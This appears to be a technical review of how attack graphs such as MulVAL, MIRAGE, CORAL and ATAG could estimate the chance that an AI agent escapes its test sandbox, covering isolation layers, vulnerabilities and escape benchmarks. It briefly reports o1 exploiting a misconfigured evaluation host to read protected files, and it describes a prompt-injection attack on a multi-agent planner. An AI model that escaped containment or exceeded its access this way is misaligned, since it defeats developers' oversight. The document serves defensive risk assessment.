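# Using attack graphs to estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape containment

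## What containment is, and what an escape probability would measure

An attack graph is a map of the steps by which an intruder could move through a computer system from a starting position to a goal. Researchers have computed such graphs since the 1990s, mostly for company networks, and have attached probabilities to the steps to estimate how likely an intruder is to reach the goal. AI developers now face a similar question, because they test AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line over many steps, on machines that the agents must not leave. Whether an attack graph of the test machine can be used to estimate how likely an agent is to escape depends on what the graph includes and on exactly what the probability measures.

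### Why agents run in isolated environments

Testing an agent means letting it run commands that nobody has read beforehand. *Sandboxing*, a manual page for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) testing program, Inspect, explains that tool calls run by default in the same process as the test. A tester who lets a model write shell commands therefore usually needs a separate place to run them. That place is the evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, software and network rules within which the agent works. Containment is the set of barriers that should keep the agent's actions inside this environment. An escape occurs when the agent crosses a boundary that the environment should enforce, for example by reaching the host machine or the internet.

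AISI's August 2025 protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling limits determine which tools a model may use and whether it may execute code. Host isolation protects the underlying machine, and network isolation controls which outside systems the model can contact.

Host isolation usually comes from a container, a virtual machine or both. A container is an isolated set of programs that shares the core of the host's operating system, the kernel. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but a single flaw in the shared kernel can compromise every container on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separated from the host by a layer of software called the hypervisor. An intruder who has taken over the entire virtual machine must still get through the hypervisor to reach the host. Network rules are separate from host isolation, so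 an agent can reach the internet without leaving its container if a rule allows it.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers alone. It cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a container alone is generally too weak to serve as a strong security boundary, and that the minimum should be a hypervisor with a container inside it. The paper's own escape test runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, as AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes, so an agent that breaks out of the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

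The idea of containment predates current AI agents. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy considered a future AI of human ability or above, which might falsify its tests, copy itself or break into other computers. An earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), warned that even testing such a system may be unsafe. Babcock and his co-authors saw containment as a tool for testing, not a lasting solution to AI safety. They divided it into seven subproblems: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation. For graceful degradation, they recommended using several different kinds of barrier, so that a bug in one does not defeat the whole system.

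They also searched the public catalogue of known flaws and found that every major virtualisation and isolation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested there were many more. They thought disconnecting the machine from the internet was also insufficient, because it does not protect the test results, the monitoring or the hardware. They asked for upper and lower bounds on an AI's ability to find particular types of vulnerability, which nobody had at the time.

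### How a barrier fails

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) gives the example of a buffer overflow. A program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a user's name. Someone enters an input too long for that space, and the excess overwrites the neighbouring memory that controls what the program does next.

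A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2022-0847, nicknamed Dirty Pipe, records a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program overwrite files it only had permission to read. Updating the kernel removes the flaw.

A misconfiguration is a setting that gives access its owner did not intend, even though the software works as designed. For example, someone shares a document with "anyone who has the link" when they meant to share it with three colleagues. The equivalent for a container is a setting that gives the programs inside it administrator powers over the host.

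A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an AI agent found one in SQLite, a small database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Zero-days make risk hard to estimate because a scanner can look up CVEs and read settings, but it has no list of zero-days to consult.

### From single flaws to a graph

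Flaws combine, and a count of them says little about how far an intruder can get. Singhal and Ou, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrate this with three machines. A firewall stands between a user's workstation and two servers, one for files and one for a database, and lets through file transfers and two kinds of remote login. The attacker sits at the workstation and wants full control of the database server. The graph contains three routes:

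- The attacker exploits a flaw in the file server's login service and takes that server over. From there, a weakness in file transfer lets the attacker add the file server to the database server's list of trusted machines, log in without a password, and use a local flaw to gain full privileges.
- The attacker uses the file-transfer weakness against the file server first, then again from the file server against the database server, and finishes with the same local flaw.
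- The attacker uses the file-transfer weakness directly against the database server and finishes with the same local flaw.

Closing the vulnerable login service on the file server blocks only the first of the three routes. Removing the file server altogether would still leave the third. But all three routes end at the same local flaw on the database server, so repairing that flaw blocks them all.

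Phillips and Swiler, at Sandia National Laboratories, set out the method in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) and credited the basic idea to a colleague, Fred Cohen. Their design took as input a library of attack templates, a file describing the network, and a profile of the attacker's skill and equipment. Each edge of the graph had a weight, which could be a probability of success, an average time or a level of effort. They proposed to get these weights from expert polls, records of past attacks and experiments, and they admitted that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. In 2002 Sheyner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University automated the construction using model checking, which searches a formal model of a system for any way of breaking a stated rule. Their rule was that the intruder never gains full control of a certain host. Longstaff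 and Wing reprinted the paper for the US Air Force in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). The tool took about five seconds for two servers behind a firewall. With two more hosts and four more kinds of attack, it took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

The graphs were large because each node described the state of the entire network at one moment, so every additional yes-or-no fact doubled the number of possible nodes. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried Sheyner's tool on ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each, and it produced a graph with ten million edges.

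Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik addressed this in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* by assuming that no step an attacker takes undoes the conditions for another. Each node can then stand for a single fact, so Sheyner's enlarged example, which has 229 yes-or-no facts, needs at most 229 nodes. MulVAL, the open-source program that Ou and colleagues built on, produces compact graphs of this kind. The assumption is plausible for company networks but somewhat less so for agents, since Marchand and colleagues watched agents crash their own environment mid-attempt and lose the access they had. Attack graphs also had difficulties besides speed. In *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, Wachter (2023) reviewed 70 types of attack graph and judged that the problems listed in a 2005 survey, including how to obtain the information a graph needs, were still partly unresolved.

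### What the probability is conditional on

Engineers define the reliability of a machine as the probability that it runs without failure for a given time. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could have a measure of the same kind and concluded that time is usually the wrong yardstick. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, however weak it is. They proposed effort instead, a broad quantity that takes in money, hours, the attacker's experience and ability, and any practice on a similar system elsewhere. If *E* is the effort spent up to the next breach, the security of the system is the distribution

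*F*(*e*) = P(*E* ≤ *e*),

the chance that an attack costing effort *e* is enough. A yearly probability needs a second quantity, namely how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues confined themselves to the first, because it describes the system, while the second describes its surroundings.

An escape probability has to be defined for a specific boundary. Marchand and colleagues count a success when the agent reads a particular file on the host, outside its container. They exclude flaws in the hypervisor, leaks through the hardware and persuasion of staff. A figure for that boundary covers escape from the container only, and a virtual machine and network rules may still stop the agent from leaving the whole environment. The boundary also includes people. Littlewood and colleagues wanted the "system" defined broadly enough to include an employee who takes a bribe.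 An attack graph of machines omits such routes unless someone adds them.

An escape probability also has to be defined for a particular agent, with particular tools and knowledge. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, the agent knew it was in a container but not which weakness the testers had planted. Results differed widely between models, and a newer version from the same company sometimes did worse than its predecessor.

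The probability of escape also depends on whether the agent tries. Marchand and colleagues told theirs to escape, so their results measure ability, not how often an agent would attempt it unasked. Littlewood and colleagues drew a related distinction between accidental breaches, which the methods of reliability engineering can handle, and intentional ones, which call for a measure of effort. Some agent behaviour falls between the two. Marchand and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o1 model, while trying to complete a hacking exercise in 2024, came across a misconfigured control interface on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files.

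For an agent, the closest equivalent to Littlewood's effort is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. Success in the tests rose roughly with the logarithm of that budget. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at a small budget does not rule out a vulnerability, and that retries and parallel copies also matter. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts by one model on one system are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is hard to derive from the single-attempt probability.

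Finally, an escape probability needs a stated period. The probability for a single test run can differ from that for a year of testing, because over a year researchers publish new CVEs, administrators change settings and developers replace the model. "A 2% chance of escape" is ambiguous on its own. A usable statement would give the chance that a named model, instructed to escape and given twenty attempts of ten million tokens each, reaches the host from a container with this month's patches.

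The biggest difference between agents and the intruders for whom researchers designed attack graphs is where they start. Sheyner's intruder begins outside the firewall with no access to either server and must first break in, whereas an agent under test begins inside. Marchand and colleagues note that code execution within the container is "granted by design", and in most of their tasks the agent also had administrator rights there. The first break-in, often the step that best protects a company network, therefore has in effect a probability of one. An estimate that came out low because breaking in is hard for an outsider would be worthless for such an agent.

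### What goes into an estimate

An attack graph is generated from facts about the system and rules about attacks. The facts are software versions, settings, and which machines can reach which. Each rule specifies what an attack step requires and what the attacker gains from it. For an AI agent, the facts and rules have to describe containers and hypervisors as well as networks.

The graph then needs a probability for each step, and earlier attempts to assign these are not encouraging. Sheyner and colleagues correctly calculated a 0.2 chance that their intruder would succeed undetected, but this result followed from a 0.8 chance of detection at one step, and they say they assigned the detection probabilities arbitrarily. Singhal and Ou use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. CVSS scores are public, but they measure severity rather than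 likelihood.

An estimate needs a separate allowance for zero-days because they appear in no list of facts, and the record that Babcock and colleagues found in isolation software gives little reason to think this allowance should be small. The estimate still needs to be checked against intrusions into real networks, direct tests of what agents can do, and the containment failures that AI companies reported in 2026. Direct tests cannot simply replace the graph. Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses in their containers, which had little monitoring, and they caution against reading the success rates as the likelihood of a complete break-in to a defended system.

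## How MulVAL derives an attack graph from facts and rules

MulVAL (short for multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis) uses logical deduction, applying its rules about attacks to the facts about a system until no new conclusion follows. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented the first version, which analysed networks of Linux machines. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) builds on it by using AI to write new rules for assessing web security, but keeps the original deduction engine.

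### What goes in

MulVAL takes as input which flaws the machines have, what an attacker could do with each flaw, how the machines and the network are set up, who has accounts where, and who may see which data. It represents each piece of information as a short statement in Datalog, a logic language. The examples below come from the 2005 paper.

| Input | Source | Example of a fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
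| Flaws present | Scanner on each machine | `vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2002-0392', httpd)` | The program `httpd` on the web server has this flaw |
| Effect of a flaw | Vulnerability database | `vulProperty('CVE-2002-0392', remoteExploit, privEscalation)` | An attacker can use it over a network to gain privileges |
| Host settings | Scanner on each machine | `networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache)` | The program runs under the account `apache` and listens on port 80 |
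| Network reachability | Firewall management software | `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` | Traffic from the internet can reach that port |
| User accounts | Administrator | `hasAccount(sysAdmin, webServer, root)` | The system administrator has full control of the web server |
| Location of data | Administrator | `dataBind(projectPlan, workStation, '/home')` | The project plan is in this folder on the workstation |
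| Security policy | Administrator | `allow(Anyone, read, webPages)` | Anyone may read the web pages |

Flaws take up two rows because the scanner and the database hold different information. The scanner uses OVAL, a language for writing machine-readable tests. Ou's doctoral dissertation, *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis* (2005), shows the OVAL definition for a flaw in Ethereal, a program for inspecting network traffic. Under this definition, the scanner reports the flaw if the machine runs Red Hat Linux 9, has a certain type of processor, and has a copy of Ethereal older than a given version.

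OVAL describes the effect of a flaw only in ordinary prose, which a program cannot reason with. MulVAL therefore took the effects from ICAT, a database run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ICAT classified each flaw by range and by consequence. The range was local if an attacker needed existing access to the machine to use the flaw, and remote if an attacker could use it across a network. The possible consequences were loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity, denial of service (crashing a program or machine) and privilege escalation (gaining rights the attacker should not have).

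The reachability facts summarise the combined effect of all firewalls, routers and switches, so MulVAL does not model those devices individually. According to the program's manual, *MulVAL*, last updated in 2013, MulVAL assumes that all machines in the same scan report can reach each other freely unless the user edits these facts. This default is cautious for an office network, but in an evaluation environment that relies on network rules for containment, it would leave out the barrier being assessed.

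### How the rules combine facts

A Datalog fact consists of a predicate, such as `hacl`, followed by the things it applies to. A name that starts with a small letter stands for one particular thing. A name that starts with a capital is a variable and can stand for anything, which is why `allow(Anyone, read, webPages)` gives permission to everybody. A rule consists of a conclusion, the symbol `:-`, which means "if", and a list of conditions that must all hold. One of MulVAL's rules, slightly shortened, reads:

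`netAccess(P, H2, Port) :- execCode(P, H1), hacl(H1, H2, Port)`

In words, if a person P can run code on machine H1, and the network lets H1 reach a port on machine H2, then P can send traffic to that port. This rule lets MulVAL model an attacker who uses one captured machine to attack the next.

The rule for a remote attack on a network service has more conditions. A program on the machine must have a flaw that is remotely exploitable and leads to privilege escalation. The program must be running as a service that listens on a port, and the attacker must be able to send traffic to that port. The facts must also list the attacker as malicious. If all these conditions hold, MulVAL concludes that the attacker can run any code on the machine with the privileges of the account that runs the program.

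The rule applies to any flaw of this type because it doesn't mention a particular program, flaw or machine. When a new CVE of this type appears, the user adds facts about it but does not need a new rule. MulVAL had only 24 rules in 2005. Other rules cover local flaws, access to files, and Trojan horses, which are harmful programs disguised as ordinary ones.

Some rules depend on each other's conclusions. An attacker who controls an account can change its files, and an attacker who can change those files can plant a Trojan horse to gain control of the account. Datalog is a subset of Prolog, and a standard Prolog system could loop through such rules forever. MulVAL uses a Prolog system called XSB, which stores each conclusion in a table when it first derives it and looks it up afterwards. The deduction therefore always ends, and the order of the rules does not affect the result.

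### An example from first access to policy violation

Ou and colleagues tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. An outer firewall separated the internet from a zone with a web server, and an inner firewall separated that zone from a file server and a group of identical workstations. The policy let anyone read the web pages but reserved the project plan for users and administrators.

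The scan found four flaws on the workstations. One, in the libpng software library, was remotely exploitable, and MulVAL derived from it that an outsider could reach the project plan. The other three were local flaws in the operating system's kernel, which did not contribute to this violation because only trusted people had accounts on those machines. The administrators repaired libpng, and MulVAL then found no violation. Repairing the kernel would have meant restarting machines that ran for months at a time, and the paper presents avoiding those restarts as a benefit of the analysis.

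That reasoning would fail for an AI agent under test, which can run code on its machine from the start. At least one of the three kernel flaws let local users gain privileges, and MulVAL's rule for local flaws requires little more than the ability to run code on the machine. Which flaws an administrator can safely ignore therefore depends on where the attacker starts.

The paper then adds two invented scanner findings to the same network to show an attack in several stages. One is a flaw in the web server program, and the other is a flaw in `mountd`, part of the file server's software for sharing folders with other machines. MulVAL's deduction runs as follows:

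1. The attacker is on the internet, and the outer firewall lets internet traffic through to port 80 on the web server. The attacker can therefore send traffic to the web server program.
2. That program has a remotely exploitable flaw and runs under the account `apache`. The attacker can therefore run code on the web server as `apache`.
3. The inner firewall lets the web server contact the file server. The attacker can therefore send traffic to `mountd`.
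4. `mountd` has a remotely exploitable flaw and runs as root, the account with full control. The attacker can therefore run code on the file server as root.
5. Root can change any file there, including programs that the workstations load from the file server. The attacker can therefore replace one of them with a Trojan horse.
6. Someone at a workstation runs the altered program, which gives the attacker control of the workstation.
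7. The project plan is on the workstation, so the attacker can read it. The policy does not allow this, and MulVAL reports a violation.

MulVAL also reported that the attacker could alter the project plan and the web pages. Ou and colleagues then changed the input so that the web pages were on the web server and traffic from the server's zone to the internal zone was blocked. MulVAL derived no violation from the new input.

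The sixth step requires someone to run the program, but MulVAL has no fact stating that anyone does. The Trojan horse rule assumes that someone eventually will. This is reasonable for determining whether an attack is possible, but estimating how likely it is to succeed within a given time would require the probability that someone runs the program in that time.

MulVAL works out everything the attacker could access before comparing the result with the policy, and it treats any access the policy does not allow as forbidden. A user can also skip the policy and ask about a single goal, such as whether the attacker can become root on a given machine. A single goal suits an escape estimate better, because the estimate concerns one boundary.

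### The logical attack graph

The 2005 version of MulVAL printed each attack path separately, as a tree of conclusions and reasons. Different paths often share most of their steps, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ou and colleagues reported in 2006 that this happened on a real network of only 20 machines. They solved the problem by drawing all the paths as one graph, which they called a logical attack graph, in which each fact appears only once.

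The graph contains two types of fact. A primitive fact comes from the input, such as a flaw or a firewall setting. A derived fact is something MulVAL has concluded, usually a privilege the attacker can gain. The attacker's goal is a derived fact. Rule nodes connect the facts, and each represents one successful use of a rule. Edges show dependence, so a derived fact points to the rule nodes that yield it, and each rule node points to the facts that satisfied its conditions.

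Rule nodes work as AND, because every condition of a rule must hold. Derived facts work as OR, because one way of reaching them is enough. The 2006 paper illustrates this with the network above, but gives the attacker a second way of changing files on the file server. If the server shares a folder with the web server and allows changes to it, an attacker on the web server can change the files through the sharing service, without attacking `mountd`. Let *W* mean that the attacker can run code on the web server, *M* that `mountd` is flawed and reachable from there, and *S* that the sharing settings allow changes from the web server. The attacker can then change files on the file server if

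(*W* AND *M*) OR (*W* AND *S*).

Repairing `mountd` makes *M* false but leaves the route through *S* open, while repairing the web server makes *W* false and closes both routes. The routes' probabilities of success are not independent, because an attacker who fails at the web server fails on both.

Ou and colleagues added an instruction to each rule that records the conclusion and conditions every time the rule is used successfully. A second program builds the graph by turning each record into a rule node and connecting it to its facts. Because the rules can feed into each other, the graph can contain loops. For example, control of the file server may let the attacker change files there, and the changed files may in turn give the attacker control of the server. An edge in such a loop is useless if its supposed cause cannot arise without its effect. The paper describes a way to find these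 edges but leaves the programming to future work. Loops are an obstacle to calculating probabilities because a Bayesian attack graph, which treats the graph as a network of conditional probabilities, cannot contain any.

### Why the graph stays small

A logical attack graph has at most one node per fact, whereas each node in the graphs of Sheyner and colleagues described the whole network.

The number of rule nodes is also limited, because it depends on how many ways there are to fill in a rule's variables. The rule for moving between machines has the most machine variables, H1 and H2, and with *N* machines there are *N*² ways to fill them in. No rule has more than a fixed number of conditions, so the rest of the graph grows in proportion to the number of rule nodes. Ou and colleagues used this to prove that the size of the graph grows no faster than *N*².

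Both papers measured how long the work takes. Ou and colleagues' 2005 tests timed only the deduction and the policy check, using artificial networks with equal shares of web servers, file servers and workstations. On an ordinary PC of the time, these steps took 0.22 seconds for 200 machines, 3.85 seconds for 1,000 and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. Collecting the facts was much slower. Scanning one machine took 236 seconds, and when the researchers ran the scanner on 33 computers around the world, only 29 had responded after 15 minutes.

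The 2006 tests covered the whole process of generating a graph, on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines. Generation was slowest when every machine could reach every other. The time then grew somewhat faster than *N*² but slower than *N*³, where *N* is the number of machines, and 1,000 machines nearly filled the computer's one gigabyte of memory. In a star-shaped network, where all traffic passes through one central machine, the number of derived facts stayed the same however many machines the researchers added, because the only route to the target led through the centre. The researchers also ran Sheyner's program on equivalent networks, and its running time rose exponentially, reaching about 15 minutes with ten machines. It ran on an older computer with a quarter of the memory, which could explain a slower run but not the exponential growth.

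The large networks in these tests were all artificial, so the results show speed but not accuracy. Speed is unlikely to limit the analysis of an evaluation environment with a few containers, virtual machines and hosts. Collecting correct and complete facts about them is harder than running the analysis quickly.

### The assumption that attackers never lose ground

The compact graph depends on the assumption that an attacker never loses a privilege once they have gained it. Ammann and colleagues had already used this assumption, known as monotonicity. Basic Datalog suits it because a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

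MulVAL doesn't need to consider the order of an attacker's steps. Suppose an attacker can break into either of two web servers. A program that tracks the state of the whole network has to examine the cases where the attacker takes both servers, in either order, and the cases where the attacker takes only one. MulVAL derives only once that the attacker can take both.

Ou gives two examples of how one attack step can prevent later ones, which MulVAL does not model. Breaking into one web server may set off an alarm that leads to further attacks being blocked. An attacker may also crash a file server and so lose the chance to plant a Trojan horse on it. Datalog cannot express the second case properly, because a rule requiring that the server is "not crashed" would mean that the attacker has no way of crashing it. The intended condition is only that the attacker can avoid crashing it. Ou therefore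 leaves the condition out and assumes that the server stays up. As a result, the graph may combine steps that an attacker could take separately but not one after the other.

MulVAL also overestimates the attacker's reach in two other ways. It assumes that an attacker who gains root on a machine obtains the passwords of everyone with an account there, and that a planted program works from any folder, although people normally run programs only from certain folders. Ou accepted false alarms to keep the rules simpler, and left administrators to judge whether a path was realistic.

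According to *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), monotonicity does not always apply but is reasonable in most cases. Ou and colleagues defended it by arguing that almost every attack stems from how someone configured the system, so an analysis meant to find and correct those settings can ignore the details of how the attack unfolds. This argument is good for determining whether a route exists, but weaker for estimating how often an attacker completes it. In tests by Marchand and colleagues, some agents crashed their own environment and lost access that the graph would treat as permanent. Monitoring that stops a test at the first suspicious command also has no effect on the graph, so an estimate based on the graph would undervalue this type of containment.

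### What a missing path means

A graph with no path to the goal does not rule out an attack, even though MulVAL tends to overestimate what an attacker can do. The overestimate applies only to attacks that the rules and facts already cover. MulVAL determines whether the attacker's goal follows from those rules and facts. Ou calls the analysis complete in the sense that it finds everything that follows from them, but it cannot find an attack that depends on a missing fact or a method missing from the rules. He accepts that every model of this kind will miss some attacks.

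MulVAL's facts can be incomplete. The scanner detects only flaws that someone has written a test for, and in January 2005 there were 202 accepted tests for Red Hat Linux. The reachability facts record where traffic may start and end but not the route it takes, so MulVAL cannot determine whether an attacker could listen in along the way. It also does not model forged sender addresses. Scans do not detect zero-days, but a user can add a hypothetical flaw to see what would follow from it.

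Ou and colleagues wrote no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information, because the database did not specify which information was at risk. MulVAL could therefore handle 169 of the 202 Red Hat flaws, or 84%. The share was lower in the wider national database, where Ou found that about 70% of flaws were labelled only with the two types of consequence MulVAL handled.

Misconfigurations often need rules of their own. The 2005 paper gives the example of `sudo`, a Linux program that lets one user run commands as another, according to a list the administrator keeps. Suppose a mistake in the list allows every user to act as a user called Joe. MulVAL would miss this until someone extended the scanner to read the list and wrote a rule for what `sudo` does. Similarly, if a setting gives a container powers over its host, MulVAL can derive an escape only if the scanner records the setting and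 a rule gives its effect.

Programs such as MulVAL can work out what an attacker could reach once the rules exist, but experts have usually had to write the rules by hand, according to *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 paper on agentic pentesting uses AI to write the rules instead, and leaves measuring their accuracy to future work.

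### How much the published rules cover

*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) examined how far researchers had filled these gaps. It found 938 academic publications that mentioned MulVAL, of which 38 extended it and 21 defined new rules. Together with the original rules, these came to 257 sets of rules for attack procedures and 92 rules describing the environment. The additions covered subjects such as Windows permissions, cloud computing, infected USB sticks and 3D printers.

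The survey compared this collection with ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, so a technique that serves several aims appears several times. The rules covered 42 of 205 entries.

| Attacker's aim | Entries in ATT&CK | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an attack (reconnaissance and resource development) | 16 | 0 |
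| Gaining initial access | 9 | 5 |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | 14 | 7 |
| Raising privileges | 12 | 4 |
| Moving to other machines | 9 | 3 |
| Exploring the system | 25 | 3 |
| Evading defences | 37 | 3 |
| Controlling captured machines from outside | 16 | 0 |

The remaining entries concern running code, keeping access, collecting and removing data, and causing damage.

Tayouri and colleagues counted a technique as covered if the rules could express at least one way of carrying it out, so coverage of even those 42 may be incomplete. The covered techniques do tend to be popular ones. They make up about 20% of the entries but 34% of the recorded links between techniques and known attacker groups. The researchers still concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. The published rules are also hard to combine because different papers use the same word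 for different things. For example, "user" can mean a person or an account on a machine.

These figures do not directly measure how well the rules cover escapes. For an agent that starts inside the system, the lack of rules for preparing an attack matters less than it would for a company network, while the thin coverage of raising privileges and evading defences matters more. Even rules that covered all of ATT&CK could miss ways to escape, because the catalogue describes how outsiders break into organisations and operate there, not how a program gets out of a test environment.

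Researchers have kept adding rules since the survey. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) covers attacks through a program's third-party components, and *ATAG* (2025) covers applications built from AI agents.

MulVAL's level of detail may be a bigger obstacle to analyzing containment than the number of rules. Ou designed it to connect well-known attack steps across many machines, not to discover new ways of taking over a single one. He deliberately left out most of what happens inside a machine and suggested that a separate study of one machine could be added to MulVAL as a single rule. Because a container and its host share one machine, such a rule would make the whole escape from the container one step in the graph. The result would then depend on how well whoever wrote the rule understood the conditions for escape.

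## Attack graphs built for containers and AI-agent systems

MulVAL's original rules mostly describe how an attacker moves between whole machines. Since 2023, researchers have written rules for movement between programs on one device, between containers, and between AI agents that work together. Each set of rules covers something an evaluation environment might contain, but none treats the agent as the attacker.

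### Programs on one device

In *MIRAGE*, Tayouri, Nachum and Shabtai (2023) applied MulVAL to firmware images, the files that package the software for devices such as home routers and web cameras. They left containers, which also run from images, to future work.

MIRAGE unpacks the image and lists every program in it. It then finds which programs read data from the network and which ones affect each other, either by sharing data or by one starting another. It identifies versions by running each program with options that usually print its version number and by using a scanner made by Intel, but some programs reveal no version. MIRAGE looks up the programs' CVEs in the US National Vulnerability Database and passes all of this to MulVAL as facts. MulVAL then produces an attack graph of the image.

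Under MIRAGE's rules, a program is vulnerable if it communicates with the internet and has a CVE of high or critical severity that can be exploited over a network. The vulnerability then spreads to any connected program that has a CVE of the same kind. In one NETGEAR router, the graph leads from `openvpn`, which handles private network connections, to `wget`, which downloads files. The two are connected because `openvpn` can start `wget`. The rules ignore the type of connection, so they don't check whether an attacker who controls the first program could trigger the flaw in the second.

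A second set of rules covers the case where an attacker has already compromised one of the open-source programs, and is used to derive what else that program could reach. This is closer to the situation of an agent under test, which also starts inside the container. But the goals in the graph are other programs in the same image, which an agent with administrator rights in its container already controls. The graph doesn't include the barrier between the container and the host.

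MIRAGE produced graphs for 92% of the 703 firmware images the researchers tested. The average image had 1.7 entry points, 3.1 open-source programs that might be compromised, and 2.5 further vulnerable programs. The highest counts were 13, 20 and 24, respectively. These figures count weaknesses flagged by MIRAGE's rules. The researchers did not compare the graphs with real attacks, so it is unclear how many of those weaknesses an attacker could use.

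MIRAGE also ranks programs by risk, multiplying each program's likelihood of exploitation by its average number of connections. The likelihood is 100% if a US government catalogue lists any of the program's CVEs as already exploited. Otherwise, it is the highest score among those CVEs from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that a CVE will be exploited somewhere within 30 days. The web server `mongoose` scored 244 with a likelihood of only 18% because it averaged 13.5 connections, while `wget` scored 142 with a likelihood of 95.8%. These scores may help someone decide what to repair first, but they are not probabilities of a break-in.

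### Containers and clusters

Containers start, stop and change so often that an attack graph of them soon goes out of date. *CORAL* (Tayouri, Sgan Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that finds attack paths between containers, ignoring changes that don't affect the graph and reusing parts of earlier graphs. In large systems, finding a similar layout and reusing its graph was about a hundred times faster than generating a new one. This could be useful for evaluation environments, which testers often create for a single run. However, an escape estimate also needs the path from a container to its host, which is a different problem from movement between containers.

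Organisations often run containers on a cluster, a group of machines managed together by software such as Kubernetes. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026) uses a system called KuTIE to build an attack graph of a live Kubernetes cluster. KuTIE builds the graph from a record of which services have recently contacted each other, by default over the last five minutes, and a scanner's list of misconfigurations. It ranks the attack paths, and a language model labels their steps with techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. The language model then uses information about the cluster to write fixes.

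Shaikh tested the repairs on a cluster built to imitate a healthcare provider's systems, with 31 planted misconfigurations. A repair counted as correct only if it removed the problem and left the services working. For misconfigurations where the right repair depended on details of the cluster, giving the model those details raised the share of correct repairs from 11.1% to 78.0%. For the others, the details made no difference. Shaikh did not separately measure whether KuTIE ranks attack paths correctly.

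KuTIE's use of recent traffic would be a weakness in a containment estimate. An agent may find a connection that the network permits but no service has used, and the traffic record would not show it. KubeHound, an earlier tool that Shaikh describes, builds its graph from saved configuration files rather than traffic, but the graph can become outdated when the cluster changes.

Some researchers have used AI to produce attack graphs. Shaikh cites Graphene, which uses AI-generated attack graphs to analyse infrastructure security, and a separate project in which language models extracted graphs from written reports of attacks. The rules and connections a model writes still need checking.

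### Applications made of several agents

*ATAG* extends MulVAL to applications in which several language-model agents pass work to each other. The attacker is an outsider who supplies text that an agent mistakes for instructions, a method known as prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break into the machines that run the agents.

ATAG adds new kinds of fact to describe the agents, the connections between them, and their weaknesses. The examples below come from one of its case studies, a trip planner, with a few names tidied.

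| Example of a fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent(citySelection)` | This agent receives the user's request |
| `outputAgent(itineraryGeneration, 'text')` | This agent gives the user the final answer |
| `hacl(citySelection, travelResearch, 'json', 'output2Input')` | The first agent's output goes directly to the second |
| `externalInteraction('internet', travelResearch, _Target, 'json')` | This agent takes in data from the internet |
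| `llmEngine(citySelection, 'GPT4o-mini')` | This agent runs on the model GPT-4o mini |
| `vulExists('GPT4o-mini', 'Malicious_Link_Injection', 'LLM_Jailbreak', 'I', _Severity)` | This attack works on the model and affects the integrity of its output |
| `missingGuardrail(citySelection, 'inputSanitization')` | Nothing filters the text that this agent receives |

ATAG and MulVAL use some of the same names with different meanings. `hacl` describes network access in MulVAL but agents passing on their output in ATAG. `execCode` refers to an attacker running code in MulVAL but lists the tools an agent has in ATAG. Anyone who wanted a single graph of the agents and the machines they run on would first have to resolve these conflicts.

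Language models have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue, so the researchers started a database. It has 44 records covering 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the tools the model had, the severity and, if the source gives it, the attack's success rate. For example, in one record, an attack that hides a malicious file among the documents the model consults has a 64% success rate against a version of Llama 3. At least 30 of the 37 versions have only one record, so a missing record is weak evidence that a model resists an attack.

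ATAG was tested on two applications, both running on GPT-4o mini. One is a trip planner with three agents, which pick the destination, research it, and write the itinerary. The attacker adds an instruction to the user's request that sends the research agent to a malicious website. Hidden text on the site then leads the planner to recommend a dangerous location. ATAG's graph of this attack has three steps, one for each agent.

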